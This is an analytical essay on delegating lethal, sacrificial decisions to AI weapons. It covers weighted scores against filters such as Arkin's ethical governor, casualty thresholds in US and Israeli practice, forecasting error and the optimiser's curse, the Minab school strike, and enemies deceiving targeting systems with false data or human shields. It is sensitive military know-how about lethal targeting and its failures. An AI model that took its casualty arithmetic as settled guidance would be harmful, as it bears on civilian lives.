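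He gives no formula, but the simplest version would score each option *a* as

Score(*a*) = w₁M(*a*) − w₂C(*a*) − w₃U(*a*) − w₄D(*a*)

where M is the military effect, C the expected number of civilian deaths, U the doubt about the target and D the cost of any delay. The w's are the moral weights, and the machine would choose the option with the highest score. Unlike a machine that minimised total harm, Omand's would count military effect in its own right, so a large enough military gain could outweigh additional deaths even if it saved nobody.

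Omand doesn't claim such a machine would be a moral agent. He compares the weights to rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, because people would control the weights and adapt them to the circumstances. He also expects the weights to make it easier to hold somebody accountable. Investigators can rarely reconstruct a decision a soldier made in three seconds under fire, but they could examine and challenge logged weights. If the machine killed wrongly, the commander who set the weights would answer for it, which is meant to close the responsibility gap.

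In 2014 Omand chaired a commission on drones whose members included retired RAF officers, ethicists and engineers. They concluded that, with the machine learning of the time, nobody could program an autonomous weapon to fight on land within the Geneva Conventions, because it could not apply distinction or proportionality. Omand says he has changed his mind because of generative AI, AI agents and AI that can write complex code.

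That progress is real, but he cites no trial in which a weapon applied either rule, and says only that it "should be possible" to train an AI to act ethically. Explicit weights are also hard to build into the kind of generative model that persuaded him, because it contains no short list of trade-offs that a commander could set. Engineers could instead have the model estimate the military effect and the civilian deaths, then combine the estimates with a simple formula. The weights would then be explicit, although nobody could fully trace how the model reached its estimates.

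### The argument from speed

Omand thinks the matter is urgent because war is becoming too fast for people. A hypersonic missile can arrive seconds after radar detects it, and an enemy can jam communications or send more drones than anyone can follow. He imagines a drone swarm attacking a British or French warship in the Strait of Hormuz. The crew could not approve every shot, so they would have to set limits beforehand and supervise, a role known as being "on the loop" instead of "in the loop". He says Russia and China have already fielded weapons that need no human approval to kill, and he sees no realistic prospect of a treaty to ban them.

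The argument is convincing for the warship, but the weights would rarely matter there. Few civilians are likely to be near a swarm over open water, and shooting down a drone doesn't kill a pilot. Omand himself considers the sea an easier setting than a crowded city. Officers deciding whether to bomb a house often have minutes or hours, and British ministers had days to consider the V-1 plan. The decision is both urgent and sacrificial when a city's air defences have too few interceptors for a barrage. Somebody then has to rank the districts, and since nobody can do that while the rockets are in the air, it is hard to see an alternative to ranking them in advance.

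Armies can record how software reaches its results without letting it fire. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025), who work for the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, call for such logging but insist that the person in the loop remain the "final and sole decision-maker". In one of their scenarios, a submarine's software can't tell whether a vessel is military or civilian, because a harpoon on board has raised its confidence that the vessel is military. A heat map shows the crew which part of the image raised the software's confidence, and they can see that the vessel is a fishing boat, whereas an autonomous weapon would have had only the confidence figure.

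### Arkin's ethical governor

Moral instructions can also take the form of a filter that rules out some attacks before the machine compares any numbers. Arkin, who argues that robots could avoid the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes, designed his ethical governor this way. The governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out. Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype for a simulated drone.

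The governor permits an attack only if there is a military need for it and somebody has authorised lethal force and taken responsibility for its use. The drone must also have identified the target with at least the certainty that people set before the mission. If it is less certain, it holds fire and may move to get a better view.

The governor then checks its prohibitions. Some come from the law of war, such as the rule against attacking hospitals, and changing these requires two-key permission. Others apply only to the mission, such as a ban on attacks outside a marked zone. If the attack would violate any prohibition, the governor blocks it and reports the reason. Otherwise, the governor checks whether the mission's orders oblige the drone to attack this kind of target. If they don't, the drone moves on, even if the attack would be lawful.

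The governor estimates casualties only after these checks. It starts with the most effective weapon and evaluates every position from which the drone could release it and still destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition and picks the remaining one that would do the least harm. It then compares this harm with a ceiling, which allows no collateral damage at the lowest of five levels of military necessity and high collateral damage at the highest. If the harm is above the ceiling, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

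This procedure doesn't always find the least harmful attack, because it stops at the first weapon that falls under the ceiling. In one simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a large bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and allowed the attack. A small missile would have had a far smaller blast, but in the prototype's invented figures, it had only a 20 per cent chance of destroying such a convoy, compared with 90 per cent for the bomb. This was close to a sacrificial decision, although the governor had no estimate of how many lives destroying the convoy would save.

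The hospital case shows most clearly how the governor differs from a weighted sum. Suppose a commander's weights give 100 points for destroying the convoy and subtract 5 for each civilian death. A machine that added up the points would bomb the hospital to reach the convoy as long as expected civilian deaths were below 20, and doubling the convoy's value would raise that limit to 40. The governor would block the strike whatever the convoy's value. In another simulation, it blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because it classed the cemetery as protected cultural property.

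A filter therefore suits moral constraints much better than a weighted sum does. It also prevents a machine from letting a target's importance make up for doubt about whether the target is there. With a weighted sum, an important enough target could justify firing at a house that probably contains only a family. Omand wants his weights to mirror the law of war, but that law forbids some attacks outright, so his commanders would need a filter as well as weights.

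Filters also have drawbacks. The governor would refuse to fire at soldiers in an empty cemetery even if they were about to massacre a village, unless an operator overrode the prohibition. Its yes-or-no tests also contain hidden numerical thresholds, because somebody has to decide how near a cemetery is too near and how certain an identification must be.

### Casualty thresholds in practice

Armed forces have set numerical limits on civilian deaths for more than twenty years. The US military called its limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Defense Daily traces it to 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, when an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into his car. Peter Gersten, the Air Force officer who ran the drone cell, recalls that a military lawyer in Florida forbade the shot because the four people around Omar might be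 civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and some months later US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. A general with a limit of six could then approve a strike with four bystanders present without an argument.

The limit was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reports that it later fell to 6 in Iraq and was as low as 1 in Afghanistan. For much of Barack Obama's presidency, it was zero for most targets. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that defence officials were by then describing a sliding scale that depended on the target's location and value.

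Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains how planners arrive at the number they compare with the limit. They first look for ways to avoid harm, such as using a delayed fuse so the bomb explodes inside the building, or attacking from a different direction. If civilians are still at risk, planners use the population density, the strength of the buildings and the time of day to estimate how many the attack may kill or injure. If the strike would be lawful, the estimate determines who may approve it. If they estimate two deaths, for example, the decision might go to a general.

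The threshold was therefore never meant to set how many civilian casualties a target is worth. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that no table lists a tank as worth two civilian casualties. Omand's proposal would require commanders to write such a table.

But soldiers could easily treat the threshold as permission. An intelligence official told BuzzFeed News that one member of a drone team, when asked how many civilians were too many to risk a strike, answered, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot." Asking for a higher limit could also become a formality. Gersten says that whenever he asked Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, for authority to risk 15 civilians, Austin told him to do what he thought best.

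The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful, though Just Security notes that the rules of engagement still link an officer's authority to a tolerated level of casualties. People who know the system disagree about the effect of low limits. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that civilians fare better when the limit is low. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a limit of zero prolonged the war against Islamic State and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. Deptula's argument is about total harm, but neither man gave figures that would settle the question.

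Thresholds are also cruder than weights. Under a limit of ten civilian deaths, a strike that will probably kill nine passes as easily as one that will kill none, unless another rule requires planners to look for a better option. With a weight, each of the nine deaths would count against the strike.

### The limits reported in Gaza

The most disputed thresholds come from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the army was using an AI system called Lavender to identify people to kill (Fortune, 2024). Two sources in their article, preserved in the AI Incident Database, said that during the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior Hamas operative Lavender marked.

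A New York Times investigation later that year drew on dozens of military documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Ynetnews's summary, an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each put up to 20 civilians at risk. Officers had approved most earlier strikes only when they expected no civilian casualties, and the limit had rarely reached ten. A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The army removed this cap two days later. Military sources described the cap as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Military Academy, thought that officers might have read it as a quota.

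The Israel Defense Forces rejected the account of Lavender in a response to the Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said that its procedures require an assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target, so a fixed allowance for a whole category of people would break its rules.

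RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems. The numerical limits are better supported than the details of how Lavender worked, because the New York Times had documents and the IDF confirmed to the newspaper that its rules for approving strikes had changed. Officers could still have assessed every strike below a limit individually, but about a dozen sources told the Times that some officers had become much less strict.

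It is also unclear how well anyone could apply a limit of 20. According to the investigation, the army often estimated the number of civilians from mobile-phone activity across a wide area rather than by watching the building. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) likewise found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

If the reports are right, Israeli commanders had already done part of what Omand recommends. They set numbers in advance in written orders, and journalists could later ask who had approved them. But writing the numbers down did not keep them low, and one change by senior officers affected thousands of strikes. The same would be true of a weight in a machine's software.

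### Eight civilians, or one civilian and five soldiers

Suppose a commander has to destroy a rocket launcher in a village. An air strike would kill 8 civilians. A raid on foot would kill 1 civilian and 5 of the commander's own soldiers. Both would certainly succeed, with the same enemy losses. If a civilian's life has a weight of 1 and a soldier's life a weight of *w*, the weighted harm is 8 for the strike and 1 + 5*w* for the raid.

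| Weight of a soldier's life | Strike | Raid | Less weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 3.5 | Raid |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | Raid |
| 1.4 | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | Strike |

A machine that minimised total harm would give everyone equal weight and order the raid. If a soldier's life counted twice as much as a civilian's, the same machine with the same forecasts would order the strike. The decision changes at a weight of 1.4, because the raid would spare seven civilians but kill five soldiers, and seven divided by five is 1.4.

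Philosophers and soldiers have argued for years about what this weight should be. Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, a major general who became the IDF's chief of intelligence, published a military ethics for fighting terrorists in 2005. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer attacked it in 2009, after Israel's first Gaza war, for putting the safety of "our" soldiers above that of "their" civilians. South Jerusalem's *Ghosts of Gaza* (2009) quotes their argument that this view "erodes the distinction between combatants and noncombatants".

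Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that this was not their view. Where a state effectively controls a territory, they wrote, it is responsible for everyone who lives there. Elsewhere its army must try to reduce harm to civilians, and they pointed to more than 150,000 warning phone calls that Israel had made in Gaza. But once the army has done so, they argued, it has no justification for endangering soldiers to protect the civilians who remain. A soldier is "a citizen in uniform", often a conscript, and the state owes him a reason for putting his life at risk.

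*Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* examines Margalit and Walzer's view that a commander should weigh harm to enemy civilians as if they were the commander's own citizens. Margalit and Walzer imagined that Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, had captured Manara, an Israeli kibbutz. They argued that if Israeli soldiers retaking it ought to run risks to spare the civilians inside, those soldiers ought to do so on any other battlefield. They also thought that warning civilians by phone was not enough, because some are too old or sick to leave, or have nowhere to go, so an army has to find out whether they have left. Doing that usually puts soldiers in danger.

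Margalit and Walzer replied to another critic, Shlomo Avineri, that a state owes its own citizens many things it doesn't owe foreigners, such as health care. It may even send soldiers on a dangerous mission to rescue only its own citizens. But in their view, citizenship stops mattering when the soldiers are themselves putting civilians at risk.

The two sides returned to the argument in 2016. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, asked why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a terrorist's neighbour who chooses not to leave. They placed the main responsibility for the neighbour's death on the terrorists. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, agreed that the terrorists bore the main responsibility but denied that they bore all of it. He noted that Kasher and Yadlin accept the rule of proportionality, which will sometimes forbid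 the attack that is safer for soldiers and so require them to take additional risk. To that extent they share his position that soldiers must accept "some risk".

Neither position translates easily into a weight. Kasher and Yadlin don't think any number of soldiers' lives should be given up to save a civilian's when the army doesn't control the territory. They would order the strike unless the expected civilian deaths were disproportionate, in which case they would forbid it. Their rule filters out disproportionate strikes. Doubling the weight of a soldier's life would misrepresent it, because the machine would switch to the raid as soon as the strike threatened 12 civilians. Margalit and Walzer say that the weight must not depend on the civilians' nationality, but they don't say what it should be. Walzer thinks it would be "inexcusably presumptuous" for a philosopher in an office to tell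 officers exactly how much risk to accept.

His advice leaves officers free to judge each case, but a machine needs a number. A commander who thought any weight from 1 to 2 was reasonable might give the machine that whole range. The machine could then act by itself when every weight in the range led to the same choice, and ask a person when they led to different ones. It would have to ask about the launcher, because the choice there changes at a weight of 1.4. People would still decide the contested cases, but only when there was time to ask them.

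### Objections to setting weights

Some values may not share a scale. The law's proportionality rule already requires commanders to compare what Just Security calls "dissimilar values". A commander may be unable to say whether the strike or the raid is worse. If they were equally bad, reducing the strike's toll from eight to seven would make it clearly better. But the commander might still be unable to choose, which suggests that the options were never equal and no single weight describes the commander's judgement.

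Defenders of weights can answer that every decision implies one. A commander who orders the raid is treating a soldier's life as worth no more than 1.4 civilian lives, and it is more honest to write the figure down. This argument is persuasive when every consideration is a number of deaths, but less so for the V-1 plan, where ministers worried about south Londoners' claim to equal protection. An engineer could add a penalty for unequal treatment but would have to say how many deaths it was worth, and it is unclear what would make any answer correct.

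Weights that people set in advance will also miss cases that nobody foresaw. Gersten makes this complaint about the casualty cut-off value, which he says took no account of the confusion of battle or how fast things happen. Omand recognises the problem and wants weights to be "adaptive, human-controlled and context-sensitive", but weights can't easily be all three at machine speed. If people have to adjust the weights, they will be too slow for the warship under attack. If the machine adjusts them, the commander no longer sets the weights he is supposed to answer for. Commanders could prepare several sets of weights and let the machine choose among them, as armies prepare different rules of engagement, but they would still have to imagine each situation beforehand.

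A field commander might not be the one to set the weights. According to BuzzFeed News, the president and the defence secretary approved the US casualty cut-off values. Elected leaders may be the right people to make such choices, but they would then have to answer for the weights, as would whoever supplied the estimates that the machine multiplied by them.

A precise number can also make a contested judgement look settled. Gersten says this was the purpose of the cut-off value. He says lawyers wanted to "quantify the morality" of strikes once they could watch them on a screen, and commanders wanted a figure that would make the lawyers stand down. But Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that setting a value forces officials to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Both may be right, because officials have that discussion when they choose the number, and officers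 can then use the number to end later discussion.

The casualty estimates are also less exact than they look. Defense Daily reports that a 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research group CNA, found that the US military had never calibrated its formal estimation process with real-world data. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the invasion of Iraq, says his team used old census figures. In Mosul in March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, killing more than 100 civilians. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there.

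No choice of weight could have corrected that mistake. Even in an ordinary case, planners might be able to say only that the strike on the launcher would kill between 5 and 11 civilians. If the forecast for the raid stayed the same, the weight at which the ranking flips could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2. A commander who had carefully chosen a weight of 1.4 would still not know which option the machine should choose.

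## Whether total harm can be forecast well enough to justify a sacrifice

Even when planners only have to estimate what one bomb will do to one building, they may not be able to tell whether it will kill 5 civilians or 11. A sacrificial decision also requires an estimate of the deaths it will prevent, which is harder because it depends on what the enemy would otherwise have done. If that estimate is wrong, a commander could accept nearly certain deaths without preventing any.

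### The break-even point

In the earlier example, a strike on a launch site will certainly kill 20 civilians, while waiting risks an attack that would kill 200. If the strike is sure to end the threat, striking and waiting have equal expected deaths when the chance of attack is 10 per cent, since a tenth of 200 is 20.

Suppose the machine estimates a 30 per cent chance that 200 people will die without a strike, when the true chance is 5 per cent. It compares the 20 deaths the strike would cause with the 60 it expects the strike to prevent, and recommends the strike. At the true chance, the strike would kill 20 people to save an average of 10, and 19 times out of 20 it would save nobody.

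Uncertainty in a forecast is not enough reason to reject a strike that is certain to kill, because the machine could also err towards waiting. If it estimated 5 per cent when the truth was 30, it would wait, and 60 people would die on average instead of the 20 a strike would have killed. That mistake adds 40 deaths, whereas striking on an estimate of 30 per cent when the truth was 5 adds only 10. Critics of a harm-minimising machine therefore have to show that its errors tend towards sacrifice, or that the comparison leaves something out.

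A forecast of total harm often leaves out the chance to learn more. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 200 people, and a strike to prevent it would kill 20. A drone could watch the launch site until evening and show whether the enemy was preparing to fire. There is a 3 per cent chance that the attack comes before evening, too soon to stop, and a 27 per cent chance that the drone gives enough warning for a strike. The expected toll of watching first is 0.03 × 200 + 0.27 × 20 = 11.4 deaths, compared with 20 for striking at once. Watching first lowers the expected toll because the commander can still strike after a warning, and avoids an irreversible strike when no attack is coming.

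Forecasts also become less reliable with each step they depend on. In the Coventry legend, a government leaves a city unwarned of an air raid to protect the secret that it is reading enemy messages. To justify this, the government would have to predict that a warning would reveal the secret, that the enemy would not discover it anyway, that the codebreakers would keep reading the messages, that commanders would use what they learned, and that this would save more people than the raid killed. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent. A sacrifice of 500 people would then have to save more than 1,500 whenever it worked in order to save more lives than it cost on average.

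### How well AI predicts conflict

Software has become good at forecasting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares language models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions concern armed conflict, such as whether violence in a country will exceed its recent average. The institute squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, then averages the results. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

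In October 2025, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with lower scores being better. Models had already overtaken the public. If they kept improving at the same rate, they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, though the institute's margin of error ran from the end of 2025 to early 2028. In the summer of 2025, an AI system built by the start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of human entrants. The case against delegation on the grounds that people forecast better therefore depends on an advantage that may not last and may already be gone.

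These results are weaker evidence about sacrificial decisions, because an average over many questions can hide a serious mistake on a few. Suppose one question in a hundred resembles the launch site, and a model always answers 30 per cent to these when the true probability is 5 per cent. This adds only about 0.0006 to its average score, a small fraction of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. A model could therefore match the best human forecasters overall and still recommend the wrong strike in every case like the launch site.

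An army would struggle to discover the mistake from its own experience. To show that attacks follow a certain kind of warning 12 per cent of the time rather than 10, it would need more than 800 comparable cases in which it waited to see what happened. Whenever it strikes, it loses the chance to find out whether the enemy would have attacked, which will also make it hard to check its forecasts later.

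Wars also start and change in ways that past data do not cover well. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh (2022) call predicting outbreaks of violence in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem" of conflict prediction, because these countries lack the most useful warning sign, which is recent fighting. Forecasters in tournaments mostly predict what will happen, whereas a commander considering a sacrifice must forecast what would happen with and without it, including how the enemy would react in each case.

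The war in Iran shows that hitting many targets does not necessarily win a war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets within a month. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory, and that leaders had confused such strikes with victory. Nobody seems to have asked the software for that forecast, so this was not a case of AI forecasting badly. But a commander who accepts civilian deaths to shorten a war needs to know whether the strikes will help win it.

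### The optimiser's curse

The option that a forecaster rates best tends to turn out worse than expected, even if the forecaster's errors average out to zero. This is because the top-rated option is usually one whose estimate happens to be too favourable. James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose a machine compares ten plans, each of which would kill 50 people. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 30 and 70. The lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true figure, so the plan that looks best will appear to kill about 19 people (50 − 1.54 × 20).

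If the machine had to choose one of these plans, its choice would not matter, because they are equally bad. The danger comes when it also has an option whose harm is well known. Suppose holding back would reliably lead to 40 deaths. The machine should hold back, but it will choose a plan instead if any of them appears to cause fewer than 40.

| Plans compared | Apparent cost of the best-looking plan | Chance that it wrongly beats holding back |
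|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 31% |
| 2 | 39 | 52% |
| 10 | 19 | 98% |
| 100 | 0 | Almost 100% |

A more thorough search therefore makes the mistake more likely, which is a drawback of using AI to generate options. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven produced courses of action for American strike units in that war, including the direction of attack and the munitions. That is a much narrower task than choosing a sacrifice, but software that can draft one plan can draft many to compare.

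Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the typical value for plans of that kind, and moving it further when the estimates are less reliable. Suppose the true death tolls of such plans average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If the estimates' errors have a standard deviation of 20, only a fifth of the difference between an estimate and 50 should be kept, because 10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.2. An estimate of 19 deaths should then be adjusted to about 44, and the machine would not carry out the plan.

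Discounting a forecast to allow for error works well when people know how large the errors are. An air force can compare its predictions of blast damage with thousands of real explosions. No similarly large set of cases exists in which a government let a town burn to shorten a war, so an engineer would have to guess how much to discount the forecast.

### The school in Minab

Errors in a machine's data can make its forecast wrong from the start. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April an Iranian prosecutor put the death toll at 156, down from an earlier official figure of 168.

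President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. But within a week, the first two stages of the military's own damage assessment indicated that American forces had hit the school, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the two by 2016. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and that the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system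 that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Cohen's sources said that senior officers also had more general warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, but bypassed them because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war.

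The Maven Smart System's role is less certain because the Pentagon has not released its investigation. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, although it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes the software, said it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its product was at fault.

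In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign had blamed the human analysts who compile target lists over many years. AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, they said in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), because even an internet search could have revealed the school. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) also holds the Pentagon responsible. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's. People left a false record in the database, software helped turn it into a target within minutes, and too few people checked the result. The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 per cent, and none of their members reviewed the site before the launch.

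Minab was not a sacrificial decision, because there is no evidence that anyone knew children were in the building and accepted their deaths. But a machine that minimised total harm would have started from the same record, and so would have counted members of the Revolutionary Guards where there were pupils. The optimiser's curse applies here too, because a site looks like a better target when its record omits a school. A search for valuable targets with few civilians nearby will therefore favour records that wrongly leave civilians out.

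*Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says a Pentagon official who took part in the investigation concluded that people should never be too sure of the intelligence they have. Larry Lewis, the analyst who found that the American military had never calibrated its casualty estimates, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that copies existing methods will make such errors faster.

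Better software could prevent some targeting errors. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some anomalies. Machines may well become better than people at noticing changes such as a new playground at a barracks. That would improve estimates of how many people a strike will kill, but not of how many deaths it will prevent later.

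### An enemy who knows the rule

The errors so far have been accidents, but an enemy who knew how a harm-minimising machine reasoned could cause them deliberately, or exploit the machine even when it made no errors.

Human shields are the simplest method. If the machine expects a launch site to kill 60 people, the enemy can protect the site by keeping 61 civilians next to it. The more reliably the machine counts civilians, the better this works. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, accused Iran of moving rocket launchers near schools and hospitals to prevent strikes, though WHYY notes that he did not connect this to the attack in Minab. Hegseth spoke for one side in the war, so the accusation needs independent evidence. Human commanders who obey the rule of proportionality give an enemy a similar incentive, but the enemy can't calculate their limit as exactly.

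An enemy can exploit the same predictability by making threats. Suppose 20 people die if the machine gives in to a threat, and 200 die if it refuses and the enemy carries the threat out. A machine that judged each threat separately would give in every time, so the enemy might make one every month, and 240 people would die each year. If the enemy knew that the machine never gave in, it might carry out a threat only once in two years, killing an average of 100 people a year. These figures are invented, but they show why a machine that aims to minimise harm might do better by committing itself to a rule.

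The commitment is hard to keep. On the day of a real threat, refusing would lead to 180 more deaths than giving in, and a machine that counted only that day's deaths would abandon its rule. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. Software can do this more convincingly than a person because fear won't make it back down. But the enemy has to believe in the commitment, and an army is unlikely to let an enemy inspect its code. The enemy may also suspect that a frightened minister could switch the machine off.

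Feeding the machine false data might be the most dangerous way to manipulate its forecast. British double agents fed the Germans false reports in 1944. An enemy could fake preparations for an attack beside a crowded shelter, let the machine bomb the site to prevent the attack, and film the people it killed.

Hiding real weapons is easier still. In Air Force Times, an interviewee named Matviyuk says automatic targeting in Ukraine captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage. The article also cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Those figures are old for this technology, but even much better recognition would not make the remaining errors random, because the enemy would look for whatever the system still got wrong. Smith and Winkler's correction would not solve this,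 because the size of past errors is a poor guide to the size of errors an enemy is trying to cause.

### The false alarm of 1983

Nuclear deterrence is the extreme case of a commitment that a harm-minimising machine could not keep. Once an enemy's missiles had killed millions of people, the machine would fire back only if that prevented further attacks, because otherwise retaliation would add to the deaths. An enemy who knew this might not be deterred. Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes the puzzle that it may be right to form the intention to retaliate, because the intention prevents a war, and still be wrong to carry it out. Engineers could avoid the puzzle by making retaliation automatic, but then millions of lives would depend on the warning of an attack being correct.

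Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later described his decision as a 50-50 guess. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

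Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe the warning and act on it within minutes, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes too far. But the false alarm came when relations with the United States were very tense, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

A machine could have reasoned much as Petrov did if its designers had given it the right figures. Suppose that on any given night the chance of an American attack was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if the satellites never missed a real attack, only about 1 per cent of warnings would be true. But nobody had a reliable false-alarm rate for a system that had only recently entered service. The system's computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and a machine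 that relied on this rating would have reported an attack.

Petrov's success doesn't prove that people are generally better than machines at judging attack warnings. We admire his doubt because the missiles did not exist, and an officer who dismissed a real attack for the same reasons would have made a terrible mistake. It helped that he could question the whole warning system, including its own reliability estimate. Engineers can build some of that doubt into a machine by requiring confirmation from a second, independent sensor, but they have to decide beforehand which parts of the system the machine should check.

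### The consequentialist case for firm rules

Because of such errors, some philosophers who judge acts only by their consequences think people should not calculate case by case. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that we should always follow a generally useful rule. In some cases breaking it would do more good, but we are so bad at recognising those cases that we would usually be wrong to think we had found one. This argument gives utilitarians a reason to accept the constraint against killing the innocent in war.

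Suppose a machine examines 1,000 situations in which killing 20 civilians might prevent a greater loss, but would do so in only 20 of them. The machine correctly identifies 18 of these. It also wrongly recommends the killing in 5 per cent of the other 980 situations, or 49 cases, so only about a quarter of its 67 recommendations are right. If each correct sacrifice saves 60 people, a net gain of 40, the correct recommendations save a net 720 lives, but the wrong ones needlessly kill 980 civilians. A complete ban on such sacrifices would be better, even though the machine judges 95 per cent of the situations correctly.

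The same figures also show how a ban can lead to more deaths. If each correct sacrifice saved 200 people, the machine's successes would save a net 3,240 lives, and 2,260 more people would die under the ban than with the machine. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused utilitarians who keep a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good of "rule-worship". His complaint is serious in war, where the people a rule fails to save are hard to identify and easy to forget. The families in Minab know whom they lost, but nobody could list the people who died because an army held back from a strike that would have prevented an attack.

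On consequentialist grounds, a firm rule does best when the possible gain from breaking it is modest, and worst when that gain is very large. This resembles threshold deontology, but it doesn't settle how large the gain must be to justify an exception. Forecasts of enormous gains are the hardest to test, and an enemy or an ambitious general has the most to gain by inflating them. One compromise is a safety margin. A commander might strike the launch site only if the estimated chance of an attack were at least 30 per cent, instead of the 10 per cent at which striking and waiting have the same expected death toll. That would prevent many mistaken strikes, but it would also allow some attacks that kill 200 people.

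The utilitarian R. M. Hare thought that the need for rules depends on who is deciding. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who would need no rules because he could work out the best act every time. Ordinary people need rules because they lack information and deceive themselves. Supporters of delegation hope that AI will come closer to the archangel. AI may be less prone to self-deception than a frightened officer, but an enemy can still feed it false information.

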